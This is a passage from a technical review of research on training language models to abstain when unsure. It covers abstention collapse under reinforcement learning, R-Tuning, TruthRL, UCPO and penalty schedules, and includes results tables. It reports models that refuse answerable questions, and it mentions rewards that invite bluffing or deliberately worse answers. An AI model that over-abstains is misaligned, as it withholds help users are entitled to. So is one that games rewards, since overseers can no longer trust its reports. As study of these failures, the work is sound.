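The first term in the brackets comes from the reward and the second from the penalty. Both are multiplied by *P*(1 − *P*), which shrinks to nearly zero as the model approaches full abstention. The reward for answering an easy question can then barely raise *P*, and the penalty can barely lower it.

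The total penalty for the drift is also small. If a model originally answered every question 88% of the time, the penalty for abstaining on everything is about 2.1β per question, or about 0.002 points at the β = 0.001 used in Gao and colleagues' experiments. By comparison, when the model has a 30% chance of being right, abstaining scores 0.4 points more on average than answering under the ternary reward.

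The proof assumes that answering every question loses points on average, that abstention is a separate action, and that the questions share a bounded internal signal. If each question has its own independent score, the model learns to answer almost exactly the questions that Chow's rule selects. Under further technical conditions, the average reward rises towards zero during the collapse, and its distance from zero shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is training time. A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement while coverage disappeared. Che and colleagues extended the proof to some models that generate text, but not to an ordinary transformer, the kind of network behind current language models.

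The evidence for transformers comes from an experiment in which researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short trivia questions, mixing easy and hard ones so that answering everything would lose points. They tracked 500 held-out questions of a kind the model answers well. Within ten training steps, the median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so the abstentions were not due to lost knowledge.

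In a control run, the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, and the median stayed at 1.000. The updates from hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering the easy ones. GRPO's division by the standard deviation did not contribute, because these runs used a method that omits it.

The collapse was not always permanent. A single run with the 7B version of the model also collapsed within ten steps and answered almost nothing for about 6,000 more. It then recovered to a median answer probability of 1.0, though the mean was only 0.65.

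These experiments made collapse easier than it may be in practice. The researchers chose the mix of questions to satisfy their condition and restricted the model's first token to either answer or refuse. They did not test models that decline in their own words. Wei and colleagues reported no collapse with the ternary reward. Che and colleagues suggest that curated questions or retrieved documents could have made answering earn more reward on average than refusing.

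Che and colleagues' remedy is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and also reports a confidence *c*, and the developer withholds low-confidence answers afterwards. The reward for the reported confidence is 1 − (*Y* − *c*)², where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Used alone, this reward would encourage a model to get worse at hard questions. A model that is right 40% of the time and reports 0.4 gets an average reward of 0.76, while one that is always wrong and reports 0 gets 1. Che and colleagues therefore add a bonus for right answers, and they prove that a bonus above 1 point removes the incentive to get worse. On the same mix of questions, coverage in the 1.5B model rose from 47% to about 80% and accuracy from 43% to 69%. They read the confidence from the model's activations, so it remains untested whether a model could learn to state it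 reliably in words.

### When the average success rate is too low

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, use the model's success rate before training to predict when a collapse will happen. In their general case, the model chooses between a safe response that always receives a reward of *b* and an attempt that receives a reward of *r* with probability *p*. To a first approximation, training should favour attempts when *pr*/*b* is above 1. In most of their experiments, the safe response is a bluff, such as calling a program correct when the reward does not check the claim. In one experiment it is "I don't know", and after a collapse the model gives that answer to problems it can solve.

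That experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. A right answer earned 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −λ. Adding λ to every reward changes nothing in the comparison and gives *b* = λ and *r* = 1 + λ. The condition for continuing to answer becomes:

*p*(1 + λ)/λ > 1, or λ < *p*/(1 − *p*)

The model solved 70.1% of the training problems when it answered, so the predicted limit on the penalty is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. In two runs with *pr*/*b* = 0.78, a penalty of about 9, the trained model answered at most 3% of the test problems. In one run at 0.94, a penalty of about 2.9, it still answered most of them. These three runs suggest that the prediction was roughly right but slightly too pessimistic.

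When this inequality fails, answering everything loses points on average, which is one of Che and colleagues' conditions for collapse. In both cases the outcome depends on the average over the training set, whereas Chow's rule applies to each question separately. Under that rule, with a penalty of 9, a model should answer a question only if it is at least 90% confident. A model that solves 70% of problems overall probably solves some of them nearly every time, and it should have kept answering those.

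According to Bottman and Oblomkov, a model can survive just below the limit because training improves its answers while making abstention more common. The model recovers if its success rate passes the break-even point before it stops attempting answers. They tested this on a logic task by comparing the normal reward with a random reward for attempts, which had the same average at the start but did not reward improvement. In nine matched pairs of runs below the limit, all nine runs with the random reward collapsed, while five with the normal reward survived and two had no clear outcome. They did not run this comparison for abstention, so the explanation is plausible but untested for the GSM8K result.

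The mathematical result behind these predictions gives only the direction of a single training step, and it replaces the interactions between individual questions with averages. The evidence for where a full training run ends up comes from experiments. These used a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and Bottman and Oblomkov note that the standard version would move the threshold.

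If the race explanation is right, a developer should begin with a mild penalty and raise it only when the model's current success rate is high enough for answering to be worthwhile under the higher penalty. In all three runs on the harder version of the logic task, a model trained first under a generous reward stayed at least 67% honest after the switch to a harsher one. Models trained under the harsher reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15%. KARL follows a similar order but switches at a fixed point, halfway through training. Bottman and Oblomkov tested their schedule only on the logic task, where the safe response was a bluff rather than an abstention.

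## Before-and-after results of supervised abstention training

Supervised abstention training usually makes a model more accurate on the questions it still answers but reduces its total number of right answers. The table below compares results from three papers. The first four rows are for the "I don't know" variant of R-Tuning, which Zhang, Diao and colleagues tested alongside their main method. The next three come from *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, and the last two from Wei and colleagues, who re-ran R-Tuning as a baseline for TruthRL. In cells with two figures, the first is for the original model and the second for the trained one.

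| Model and test questions | Coverage (%) | Attempted-answer accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, trained subjects | 100 → 44.0 | 41.5 → 87.1 | 41.5 → 38.3 |
| LLaMA-13B, ParaRel, new subjects | 100 → 30.2 | 34.5 → 76.1 | 34.5 → 23.0 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU, trained subjects | 100 → 42.5 | 41.4 → 57.5 | 41.4 → 24.4 |
| LLaMA-13B, MMLU, new subjects | 100 → 48.3 | 47.6 → 67.3 | 47.6 → 32.5 |
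| Llama-2-7B-chat, TriviaQA | 34.6 | 82.6 | 28.6 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat, TriviaQA | 41.1 | 82.5 | 33.9 |
| Llama-2-70B-chat, TriviaQA | 66.4 | 87.0 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, average of four sets | 85.2 → 53.4 | 37.7 → 37.3 | 32.1 → 19.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, average of four sets | 84.1 → 21.1 | 27.0 → 46.4 | 22.7 → 9.8 |

Many of these figures are calculated from published ones. Zhang, Diao and colleagues report coverage and accuracy on attempted answers, which multiply to give overall accuracy. The other papers report the shares of right and wrong answers, which add up to coverage. The TriviaQA rows show only the trained models because the paper's tables give no accuracy for the original models.

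### How much of R-Tuning's gain is filtering

ParaRel is a collection of short factual questions, such as which country Georgi Parvanov is a citizen of. Zhang, Diao and colleagues trained on 5,575 of these questions from 15 subject areas, then tested on 5,584 others from the same areas and 13,974 from 16 new areas. They split MMLU in a similar way, with 2,448 training questions. Their models were pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. In the variant shown above, they replaced the training answer to each question the model got wrong with one of 16 phrases, such as "It is not known".

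On ParaRel subjects covered in training, LLaMA-13B's accuracy on the questions it attempted rose from 41.5% to 87.1% after abstention training. The original model, given only the questions that the trained model chose to answer, got 78.5% of them right. Choosing which questions to answer therefore accounts for about 37 points of the rise, and better answers account for the other 8.5. The gain from better answers was 7.1 points on new ParaRel subjects and 1.9 and 4.8 points on the two MMLU sets. Across three model sizes and four test sets, the trained model did better than the original on the same questions in ten of twelve comparisons.

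Those better answers may not come from learning to abstain. Zhang, Diao and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on the reference answers to all the training questions, with no abstentions. Its overall accuracy on the trained ParaRel subjects rose from 41.5% to 66.5%, so practice on this kind of question was enough for a large gain. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, because the grader looked for the right answer in the first few tokens of the reply, and a model without instruction training may not put it there. The abstention-trained model had similar practice on the questions it already knew.

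The baseline model, trained on answers alone, got 28 more questions right per hundred than the abstention-trained model. It also got 33.5 wrong per hundred, compared with 5.7 for the abstention-trained model.

Over-abstention can also be calculated from the published figures. Of every 100 questions on the trained ParaRel subjects, the original LLaMA-13B got 41.5 right. The trained model answered 44, including about 34.5 of those the original got right. It therefore abstained on the other 7, or 17% of the questions that the original got right. The rate was 40% on new ParaRel subjects, and 43% and 37% on the MMLU sets.

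LLaMA-7B abstained far more on MMLU, answering only 9.6% of questions on trained subjects and 13.0% on new ones. It abstained on more than 80% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly. Many of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses, because the original model scored only 26.8% on trained subjects and 31.1% on new ones, and random guessing among MMLU's four options would score about 25%.

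Zhang, Diao and colleagues tried to reduce abstentions with a second stage of training. For each question, they computed one loss for the right answer and one for an abstention, then trained on the smaller, which reinforced the response the model was already closer to giving. For LLaMA-13B on new ParaRel subjects, this raised coverage from 30.2% to 55.8% and lowered accuracy on attempted questions from 76.1% to 60.4%. These figures imply that right answers rose from 23.0% to 33.7% of all questions and wrong answers from 7.2% to 22.1%.

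### When the model answers and adds how sure it is

Results for "R-Tuning" can refer to the main form, which answers every question and adds "I am sure" or "I am unsure", or to a variant that may abstain on more than half of the questions. Zhang, Diao and colleagues evaluated the main form by average precision, which ranks answers by confidence and averages the accuracy of the top-ranked ones over many cut-offs. The main form scored higher than ordinary fine-tuning in ten of twelve comparisons. On new ParaRel subjects, LLaMA-13B scored 77.3 with R-Tuning and 64.1 with ordinary fine-tuning, but LLaMA-7B scored lower with R-Tuning, at 74.6 compared with 78.1.

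Average precision mixes the quality of the answers with the quality of the ranking, and a further experiment separates them better. The researchers sampled ten answers to each training question and attached "I am unsure" to the half of the questions whose answers varied most. They then compared the resulting model's overall accuracy with that of a model fine-tuned on the same reference answers without the statement. The 7B and 13B models were more accurate when trained with the statement in all eight comparisons, by 0.9 to 7.6 points.

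Filtering cannot explain that gain, because both models answered every question. The gain is the best evidence in this early work that training on uncertainty can improve the answers themselves. The researchers speculate that learning to predict "sure" or "unsure" changes the network's internal state in a way that helps it answer easier questions. In their training method, the model is given every right answer and never abstains, so the gain may not carry over to training with "I don't know" as the target.

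### Strict and lenient labels on the same model

Two early studies trained Llama-2 chat models on TriviaQA but used different rules for what counts as known. *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?* counted a question as known only if all ten sampled answers were right, while *Alignment for Honesty*, by Yang and colleagues, required only one right answer out of ten.

Under the strict rule, the 7B model answered about a third of the test questions and got 82.6% of those right. It abstained on 43% of the questions labelled known, which the original model had answered correctly in all ten attempts. Its abstentions were still better than random, since about 71% of them fell on questions labelled unknown, which made up 55% of the test set.

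The paper's main score, the truthful rate, adds the share of right answers to the share of abstentions on questions labelled unknown. The 7B model scored 74.8%. A question counts as unknown even if the original model answered it correctly nine times out of ten, so abstaining on it raises the score. Yang and colleagues measured the original 7B model's accuracy on TriviaQA at 69.1%, compared with 28.6% after strict training. They used a different grader and a slightly different set of questions, but the gap suggests that strict training removed more than half of the model's right answers.

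Yang and colleagues trained on 8,000 questions, half of which the model had answered correctly and half incorrectly. They compared three ways of writing the target responses. The simplest used either a correct answer or an apology for not being able to answer. The second added a phrase such as "I'm fairly confident that" before the answer. The third turned each of the ten responses sampled per question into a training example, so a question with three right answers produced three examples of answering and seven of abstaining. The table shows the results for Llama-2-13B-chat, in percent.

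| | Abstains where the original was right | Abstains where the original was wrong* | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, plain prompt | 0 | 0 | 73.7 |
| Original model, prompt allowing abstention | 12.5 | 33.8 | 64.7 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 0 | 0 | 71.5 |
| Abstention labels | 9.9 | 47.7 | 71.3 |
| Abstention labels and confidence in words | 10.7 | 58.9 | 73.3 |
| One example per sampled response | 15.9 | 67.7 | 68.9 |

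*Leaving out questions that the model now answers correctly.

The trained models used the prompt that allows abstention, so the second row is the fairer baseline. Compared with that row, the simplest recipe made the 13B model abstain less often where the original had been right and more often where it had been wrong. The 7B model improved only where the original had been right. With the prompt alone, it abstained on 36.6% of the questions it could otherwise answer, and its accuracy was 44.6%. Training with confidence phrases cut abstention on those questions to 11.4% and raised accuracy to 68.1%, restoring many right answers that the prompt had suppressed. However, the model also abstained less often where the original had been wrong (56.0%, down from 62.1%).

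The accuracy column is hard to interpret. The 13B model trained with confidence phrases abstained on 10.7% of the questions that the original model got right, equivalent to 7.9 points of overall accuracy. Yet its accuracy fell by only 0.4 points, so something else must account for at least 7.5 points. The model may have corrected previously wrong answers. Yang and colleagues' accuracy measure also accepts right answers that come with an "I don't know" phrase. They describe such mixed responses as rare, which favours real corrections, but the published figures don't separate the two.

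For the same reason, coverage cannot be calculated exactly. The 7B model abstained on 11.4% of the questions that the original model got right (69.1% of the total) and on at most 56.0% of those it got wrong (30.9%). It therefore abstained on at most about 25% of all questions and answered at least about 75%. The strictly trained 7B model answered 34.6%.

The labelling rule probably explains part of this difference, since raising the strict rule's threshold led to more abstentions and fewer right answers. But the study with the strict rule also used almost ten times as many training questions, up to ten passes through the data instead of two, and a learning rate 100 times higher. Any of these could have changed the model more.

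### Results on other models and questions

Abstention training did not always reduce accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained three other 7B chat models with the confidence-phrase method and compared each with its original version under the plain prompt. Accuracy fell from 58.9% to 51.2% for Baichuan2 and from 41.9% to 38.2% for InternLM, but rose from 44.4% to 49.6% for Qwen.

A small amount of extra data can change how often a model abstains. Yang and colleagues trained a 13B model on 8,000 TriviaQA questions, with one example per sampled response. It abstained on only 4.2% of the MMLU questions that the original model got right. When they added 284 MMLU questions to the training data, that rate rose to 44.6% and MMLU accuracy fell from 49.9% to 33.7%. With confidence phrases, the same addition raised the rate only from 1.0% to 5.3% and lowered accuracy by about one point.

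Larger models also seem to lose less from abstention training. Under the strict rule, coverage rose from 34.6% for the 7B model to 66.4% for the 70B model, and attempted-answer accuracy rose too. A larger model knows more answers, so its training set has fewer abstention labels. Part of the 70B model's higher coverage may also come from how the researchers selected it. They normally kept the version that did best on validation data, but for the 70B model they used the last version because the one with the lowest validation loss wrongly refused many known questions.

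In the strict study, a second round of training also recovered many right answers. The researchers trained the 7B model on half of the data as before. They then used direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of responses, to favour a correct answer over an abstention on known questions and an abstention over a wrong answer on unknown ones. The model answered 39.3% of questions correctly, compared with 28.6% after supervised training alone. Abstentions on questions labelled unknown fell from 46.2% to 38.6% of the test set, so the model also answered more of the questions on which it was unreliable.

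All of these recipes need questions with reference answers. *I Don't Know* (2024) describes a method that uses ordinary pretraining text instead. The researchers add a token to the model's vocabulary to represent a lack of knowledge, and change the pretraining objective so that the model moves some probability to this token when it is uncertain what comes next. For example, the model can produce the new token where it would have wrongly answered "Germany". The researchers expected this behaviour to carry over to question answering, and report that their experiments confirmed it. They also report that the token makes the model's factual statements more precise by filtering out answers that would have been wrong.

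### The later re-run of R-Tuning

Wei and colleagues tested R-Tuning on newer, instruction-tuned models, using Natural Questions, CRAG, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. They labelled a question as unknown only after 256 wrong responses, whereas the original paper used a single attempt.

Without retrieved documents, the share of questions Llama-3.1-8B answered fell from 85.2% to 53.4% after training, while its accuracy on the questions it answered barely changed, from 37.7% to 37.3%. Withholding answers at random would give the same result. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 27.0% to 46.4%, but it answered only 21.1% of the questions after training, and its number of correct answers fell by more than half.

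The level average for Llama conceals opposite changes, as the arithmetic for each question set shows:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Coverage (%) | Attempted-answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CRAG | 84.6 → 65.3 | 47.4 → 39.5 |
| Natural Questions | 93.1 → 68.4 | 47.2 → 37.9 |
| HotpotQA | 87.9 → 49.9 | 38.7 → 46.5 |
| MuSiQue | 75.2 → 29.7 | 14.0 → 15.2 |

On CRAG and Natural Questions, the model did worse than it would have by withholding answers at random, probably because fine-tuning made its answers less accurate. When Wei and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on answers alone, it answered every question and got 24.8% right on average, compared with 32.1% for the original model, which abstained on some. Zhu and colleagues saw a similar drop on TriviaQA when they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B without abstention targets.

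Compared with this damaged model, the R-Tuning model gave 80% as many right answers and only 45% as many wrong ones. If both models lost the same amount of answering ability, the R-Tuning model's abstentions were much better targeted than random ones, which roughly offset the damage. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered Qwen's overall accuracy only from 22.7% to 21.3%, which may be why its accuracy on attempted answers rose.

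The wording of the training targets also mattered. In another baseline, Wei and colleagues labelled questions by the same rule but trained each model on its own reasoning, ending in either a correct answer or "I don't know". Right answers hardly changed for either model, at 31.7% for Llama and 23.8% for Qwen. But the training failed to teach abstention to Llama, which answered slightly more questions than before, and its attempted-answer accuracy fell to 35.8%.

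R-Tuning had smaller drawbacks when the models received retrieved documents with each question. In this setting, it raised Llama's attempted-answer accuracy from 41.1% to 45.1% and its overall accuracy from 37.7% to 40.1%, while coverage fell only from 91.8% to 88.9%. Qwen's attempted-answer accuracy rose from 45.4% to 51.4%, but its overall accuracy fell by about one point.

### Whether the models learn what they know

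All three founding studies argue that training teaches a model to recognise the limits of its knowledge. Their main evidence is that abstention carries over to questions unlike those in training. R-Tuning raised LLaMA-13B's accuracy on the questions it attempted in subjects that its training had not covered. The strictly trained Llama-2-7B abstained on 98% of questions about invented entities, although prompting alone had already reached 92%.

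Yang and colleagues built two sets of 1,000 questions to test whether a trained model abstains when it can't answer and still answers when it can. One set asks who wrote particular scientific papers from 2023, which the model could not have learned. The other contains simple questions that the model had generated and answered correctly. After training with numerical confidence statements, the 13B model abstained on 87.3% of the first set and 5.1% of the second. With plain abstention labels, the figures were 34.2% and 8.0%. The difference between the two sets is large, but every question in the first has the same form, so the model could have learned to abstain whenever it is asked who wrote a paper, regardless of whether it could answer.

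A model could also learn from the training labels to spot questions that are hard for any model, such as those about obscure people. When Zhang, Diao and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 each R-Tuning training question five times, its answers on ParaRel varied more for the questions that LLaMA had got wrong. Comparing a model before and after training cannot show whether it learned to recognize what it doesn't know or what is hard for models in general, because either would lead it to abstain on questions that the original got wrong. The comparison also cannot show that training was necessary, since the original model's confidence might have identified the same questions.

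The strict study came closest to separating self-knowledge from general difficulty by training Llama-2-7B-chat on labels made from the mistakes of two other models, Mistral-7B and Baichuan2-7B. If only general difficulty mattered, these labels should have worked nearly as well as Llama's own. Coverage fell from 34.6% with Llama's labels to 21.7% with Mistral's and 10.6% with Baichuan2's, but accuracy on attempted answers rose only slightly, from 82.6% to 84.7% and 83.8%. If the model had simply become stricter about its own confidence, withholding so many more answers should have improved accuracy more. This supports the view that a model's own labels tie its abstentions to its own knowledge. However, the borrowed sets also contained more "I don't know" targets, so the experiment changed both whose mistakes the model learned from and how often it saw an abstention.

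## Before-and-after results of reinforcement learning

Rewarding abstention during reinforcement learning raises attempted-answer accuracy more than R-Tuning does on the same models, and it loses fewer correct answers. Wei and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B without retrieved documents and found an attempted-answer accuracy of 60.2% and an overall accuracy of 31.0% with the ternary reward, compared with 37.3% and 19.9% with R-Tuning. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern.

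Since reinforcement learning also gives a model practice in answering, several studies include a control, which is the same model trained for accuracy alone.

### TruthRL and its accuracy-only control

Wei and colleagues trained models on CRAG, a factual question-answering benchmark, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. Most questions in Natural Questions need a single fact, while those in HotpotQA and MuSiQue require combining several. The models answered either from memory or with retrieved documents. The control was trained with the binary reward, which penalizes abstentions and wrong answers equally. The table shows averages across the four test sets. Coverage and attempted-answer accuracy are calculated from the published shares of right and wrong answers.

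| Model and training | Coverage (%) | Attempted-answer accuracy (%) | Overall accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | | | |
| Qwen, original | 84.1 | 27.0 | 22.7 |
| Qwen, binary reward | 99.2 | 28.8 | 28.6 |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 31.5 | 59.0 | 18.6 |
| Llama, original | 85.2 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama, binary reward | 100 | 36.7 | 36.7 |
| Llama, ternary reward | 51.5 | 60.2 | 31.0 |
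| **With documents** | | | |
| Qwen, original | 85.1 | 45.4 | 38.6 |
| Qwen, binary reward | 98.0 | 48.9 | 47.9 |
| Qwen, ternary reward | 52.2 | 72.0 | 37.6 |
| Llama, original | 91.8 | 41.1 | 37.7 |
| Llama, binary reward | 99.9 | 52.3 | 52.2 |
| Llama, ternary reward | 63.2 | 70.3 | 44.4 |

Without documents, Qwen's accuracy on the questions it attempted more than doubled, but it gave fewer correct answers than before because it had stopped answering more than half of all questions.

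Llama with documents improved on both measures, and its overall accuracy rose on all four test sets. Filtering out wrong answers cannot explain this rise, because withholding an answer never adds a correct one. The abstention reward cannot explain it either, because the same model reached 52.2% overall when trained for accuracy alone, 7.8 points higher than with the ternary reward. The ternary-trained model may have learned less about how to answer, or it may have withheld answers it would have got right. Some of the accuracy-only model's extra correct answers are probably lucky guesses.

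Llama learned which answers to withhold when trained with the abstention reward. If the control had withheld answers at random until it matched the ternary model's coverage, it would have answered about 33% of all questions correctly, while the ternary model answered 44.4% correctly. The control's attempted-answer accuracy was 11 points above the original model's, and the ternary model's was another 18 points higher. Without documents, accuracy training barely changed attempted-answer accuracy for either model, so almost all of the rise in that setting came with the abstention reward.

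The effect carried over to test sets the models had not trained on, though unevenly. On Natural Questions without documents, Llama's wrong answers fell from 49.2% to 30.9% while its right answers stayed at about 44%. On MuSiQue, Qwen answered only 9% of questions, and its right answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%. The choice of grader made little difference, as the trained Llama's share of wrong answers on CRAG varied by only two percentage points across three language models used as judges.

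### Whether the model learned its knowledge boundary

Wei and colleagues argue that the trained model recognises its "knowledge boundary", abstaining when it lacks knowledge rather than from general caution. Their main evidence comes from a subset of hard CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. With documents, the trained Llama model abstained on 84.5% of these questions and got the other 15.5% wrong. Models trained for accuracy alone answered nearly all the questions in the subset incorrectly.

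This subset cannot reveal over-abstention, because abstaining on a question that nearly every method gets wrong is almost always a good choice. On the full test set, Llama abstained on 24.0% of questions and got 19.4% wrong, so it abstained on about 55% of the questions it did not get right. The higher rate on the hard subset shows that it abstains more often on harder questions, and that its remaining wrong answers fall disproportionately on questions that other methods could answer. As with supervised training, the model may have learned which questions are hard for models in general.

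The training record provides some evidence about the model's own ability. The share of abstentions rose during training in groups that contained only abstentions and wrong answers, and fell in groups that also contained a right answer. Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the groups, since a group with many abstentions has fewer chances to include a right answer.

Wei and colleagues sampled several responses per question from the original Llama and took the most common one. With more samples, this method produced fewer wrong answers, more right answers and more abstentions. Training the model for accuracy nearly eliminated the abstentions.

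On CRAG's comparison questions, which tempt models to guess (for example, which of two things is larger), training raised correct answers from about 50% to 69% and abstentions only from 10.7% to 14.6%. The model therefore improved mainly by answering more questions correctly, rather than by abstaining more often. Wei and colleagues give no result for the binary reward on these questions, so training with that reward might have worked as well.

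Wei and colleagues' hybrid reward, which favours abstaining on questions that the original model never got right, did not improve on their ternary reward. Adding labels for these questions to the ternary reward lowered Llama's average overall accuracy with documents from 44.4% to 42.1% and left wrong answers at about 19%. Wei and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the labels staying fixed while the model's knowledge changes. Zhu and colleagues described the same problem in supervised training.

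### Rewards that adapt to the model's success rate

A fixed abstention reward can fail when the training questions are too hard. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *UCPO*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and proposed an alternative. Their method compares right and wrong answers only with each other, so abstentions do not affect the advantage of an answer. An abstention then receives a fraction γ of a right answer's advantage:

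γ = [*w*/(*u* + *w*)] × (1 − *u*) − [*r*/(*r* + *w*)] × *u*

Here *r*, *w* and *u* are the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions in the group. The first term encourages abstention when wrong answers are common, and the second discourages it when the model already abstains often and its answers are mostly right. In a group of eight with two right answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, γ is about 0.42. Zeng and colleagues describe equal shares of the three responses as neutral, but the formula gives 1/6, which slightly favours abstaining. Training uses only groups that contain both right and wrong answers. When groups are small, the method also smooths γ across the batch and widens its range.

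The researchers trained and tested the models separately on mathematics and on multiple-choice questions. Each cell below gives attempted-answer accuracy followed by overall accuracy, both averaged over the test sets. The fixed reward is 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for an abstention and 0 for a wrong answer. Under GRPO, this is equivalent to rewards of +1, 0 and −1, because GRPO rescales the rewards within each group.

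| | Original | Accuracy reward | Fixed abstention reward | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, mathematics | 19.1 / 19.1 | 20.1 / 20.0 | 24.9 / 5.6 | 28.5 / 19.0 |
| Llama, multiple choice | 43.9 / 43.9 | 49.3 / 49.3 | 56.6 / 39.3 | 58.6 / 35.7 |
| Qwen3, mathematics | 75.5 / 75.5 | 75.6 / 74.5 | 76.7 / 73.0 | 79.6 / 72.7 |
| Qwen3, multiple choice | 71.9 / 71.9 | 73.5 / 72.5 | 77.0 / 68.9 | 79.7 / 64.0 |

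The overall figures are calculated from the published F1 scores, assuming that F1 is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies. Under this assumption, the calculated abstention rates for Llama match the published 39% and 47%.

UCPO had the highest attempted-answer accuracy in every row, but it never gave more correct answers than the original model. Zeng and colleagues interpret the gains as better calibration rather than stronger reasoning. UCPO's main advantage over the fixed reward was on mathematics with Llama. There, with the fixed reward, abstentions rose towards 100% during training and overall accuracy fell to 5.6%. KARL also tries to avoid this problem, known as the abstention trap. In the other three rows, the fixed reward gave more correct answers than UCPO.

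To check whether UCPO's abstentions fell on hard questions, the researchers gave the model trained for accuracy the multiple-choice questions that Qwen3 had declined to answer. It got 46.0% of them right on average, compared with 73.5% of all questions, so they were harder but often answerable. On MMLU-Redux2, a corrected version of MMLU, it got 55% of the declined questions right. The researchers point out that guessing between two remaining options would succeed half the time, so some of these correct answers may not reflect knowledge.

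The pattern held for a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Compared with a prompt that allowed abstention, UCPO raised the model's attempted-answer accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 76.9% to 87.1%, while overall accuracy fell from about 76% to 68%. Three training runs of Llama with different random seeds gave attempted-answer accuracies within 1.4 points of one another, so random variation probably does not explain the gains.

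*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes a smaller change to TruthRL. It does not change the ternary reward or the advantages of answers, but it adds 1 − 2*p* to each abstention's advantage, where *p* is the share of right answers among the attempts in its group. In the birthday example with three wrong dates, this raises the abstention's advantage from about 1.7 to 2.7. If every attempt were right, the method would subtract 1.

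TIAR made almost no difference to accuracy compared with plain TruthRL. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 CRAG questions and tested on AbstentionBench, which includes many questions with no proper answer. Llama's average accuracy was 72.6% with TIAR and 72.7% with plain TruthRL, and TIAR was more accurate on 11 of 24 test sets. TIAR's abstention score, which combines how many unanswerable questions the model declined with how many of its abstentions were warranted, was higher on 17 of 31 test sets. A method with no effect could produce similar counts, and each result comes from a single training run.

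According to the paper's abstract, TIAR has the best abstention scores in five of six categories. On the six representative test sets listed in the paper, TIAR leads or ties on two with Llama and on three with Qwen3-8B. The paper gives no results for the models before abstention training, so readers cannot tell from it how the training changed accuracy. It does include a second comparison of TruthRL with R-Tuning. TruthRL was more accurate on five of the six sets with Llama, by up to 14 points, but the two were within about two points of each other on every set with Qwen3-8B.

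### Raising the penalty for wrong answers

In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) used a method they call "reinforced hesitation" to train a separate model for each of several values of λ, the penalty for a wrong answer. A right answer earns 1 and an abstention earns 0. When λ = 0, an abstention earns no more than a wrong answer, so the model trained with this value serves as the accuracy-only control.

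Qwen3-1.7B was first trained on Knights and Knaves, logic puzzles in which the solver works out who is lying. The control was right on about 84% of puzzles. With λ = 1, the model was right on about 95% of the puzzles it attempted but only 77.5% of all puzzles. Accuracy on attempted puzzles passed 99% at λ = 10, and at λ = 20 the model abstained on every puzzle.

The λ = 10 model almost collapsed too. Around step 80 of training, it abstained on 97% of the easy puzzles. By step 300, it abstained on 10% of the easy puzzles and still on more than 95% of the hard ones. Mohamadi and colleagues take the recovery as evidence that the model was learning when to answer and had not lost the ability to solve puzzles.

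On the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, a mild penalty reduced accuracy much less than a severe one. The researchers tested Qwen3.5-4B on 2,538 problems, with 16 attempts at each.

| Penalty λ | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Attempted-answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | 88.6 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | 93.3 |
| 10 | about 63 | 2.8 | 95.8 |

Raising the penalty from zero to λ = 1 removed about five wrong answers and one right answer per hundred problems. Raising it from 1 to 10 removed 3.5 more wrong answers and about 25 more right ones. If the two models answered the problems equally well, about 88% of the extra answers withheld at λ = 10 would have been right. Under a penalty of 10, answering improves the expected score only when confidence is above 91%. The 88% average is just below that threshold, so the model probably withheld many answers that were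 above it.

Asking the model again recovers some of the lost answers. When the λ = 1 puzzle model abstained, Mohamadi and colleagues repeated the question up to 64 times and took the first answer. Abstentions fell from 19.5% to 0.5% and right answers rose from 77.5% to 92.5%, so about four in five of the new answers were right. On MATH, the λ = 1 model reached 90.3% with up to 16 attempts per problem. The control reached a slightly higher 91.1% by a majority vote over 16 answers, but the λ = 1 model needed only 1.4 attempts on average.

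Zeng and colleagues sampled 16 responses per multiple-choice question from the UCPO-trained Qwen3-8B and withheld the answer if any response was an abstention. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 81.1% to 90.9%, but more questions went unanswered. A trained model can therefore abstain on a question in one sample and answer it in another.

### Training one model for every threshold

Developers would not need to train a separate model for each penalty if a single model could adjust to a threshold in its prompt. Two groups tried to train such a model, and neither got it to work well. Mohamadi and colleagues varied λ between 0 and 10 during training and stated its value in the prompt. The model's abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across that range, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

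Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, got a similar result with Qwen3-4B. They stated a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and used Kalai and colleagues' rule to set the matching penalty for wrong answers. The trained model abstained too often even at *t* = 0, where wrong answers carry no penalty, and often performed worse there than a model trained for accuracy. Its abstention rate barely changed with the stated threshold.

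They then had the model answer every question and state a confidence *c*, and withheld low-confidence answers afterwards, as in Che and colleagues' remedy for collapse. One version of the reward is:

reward = *Y* − (*Y* − *c*)²

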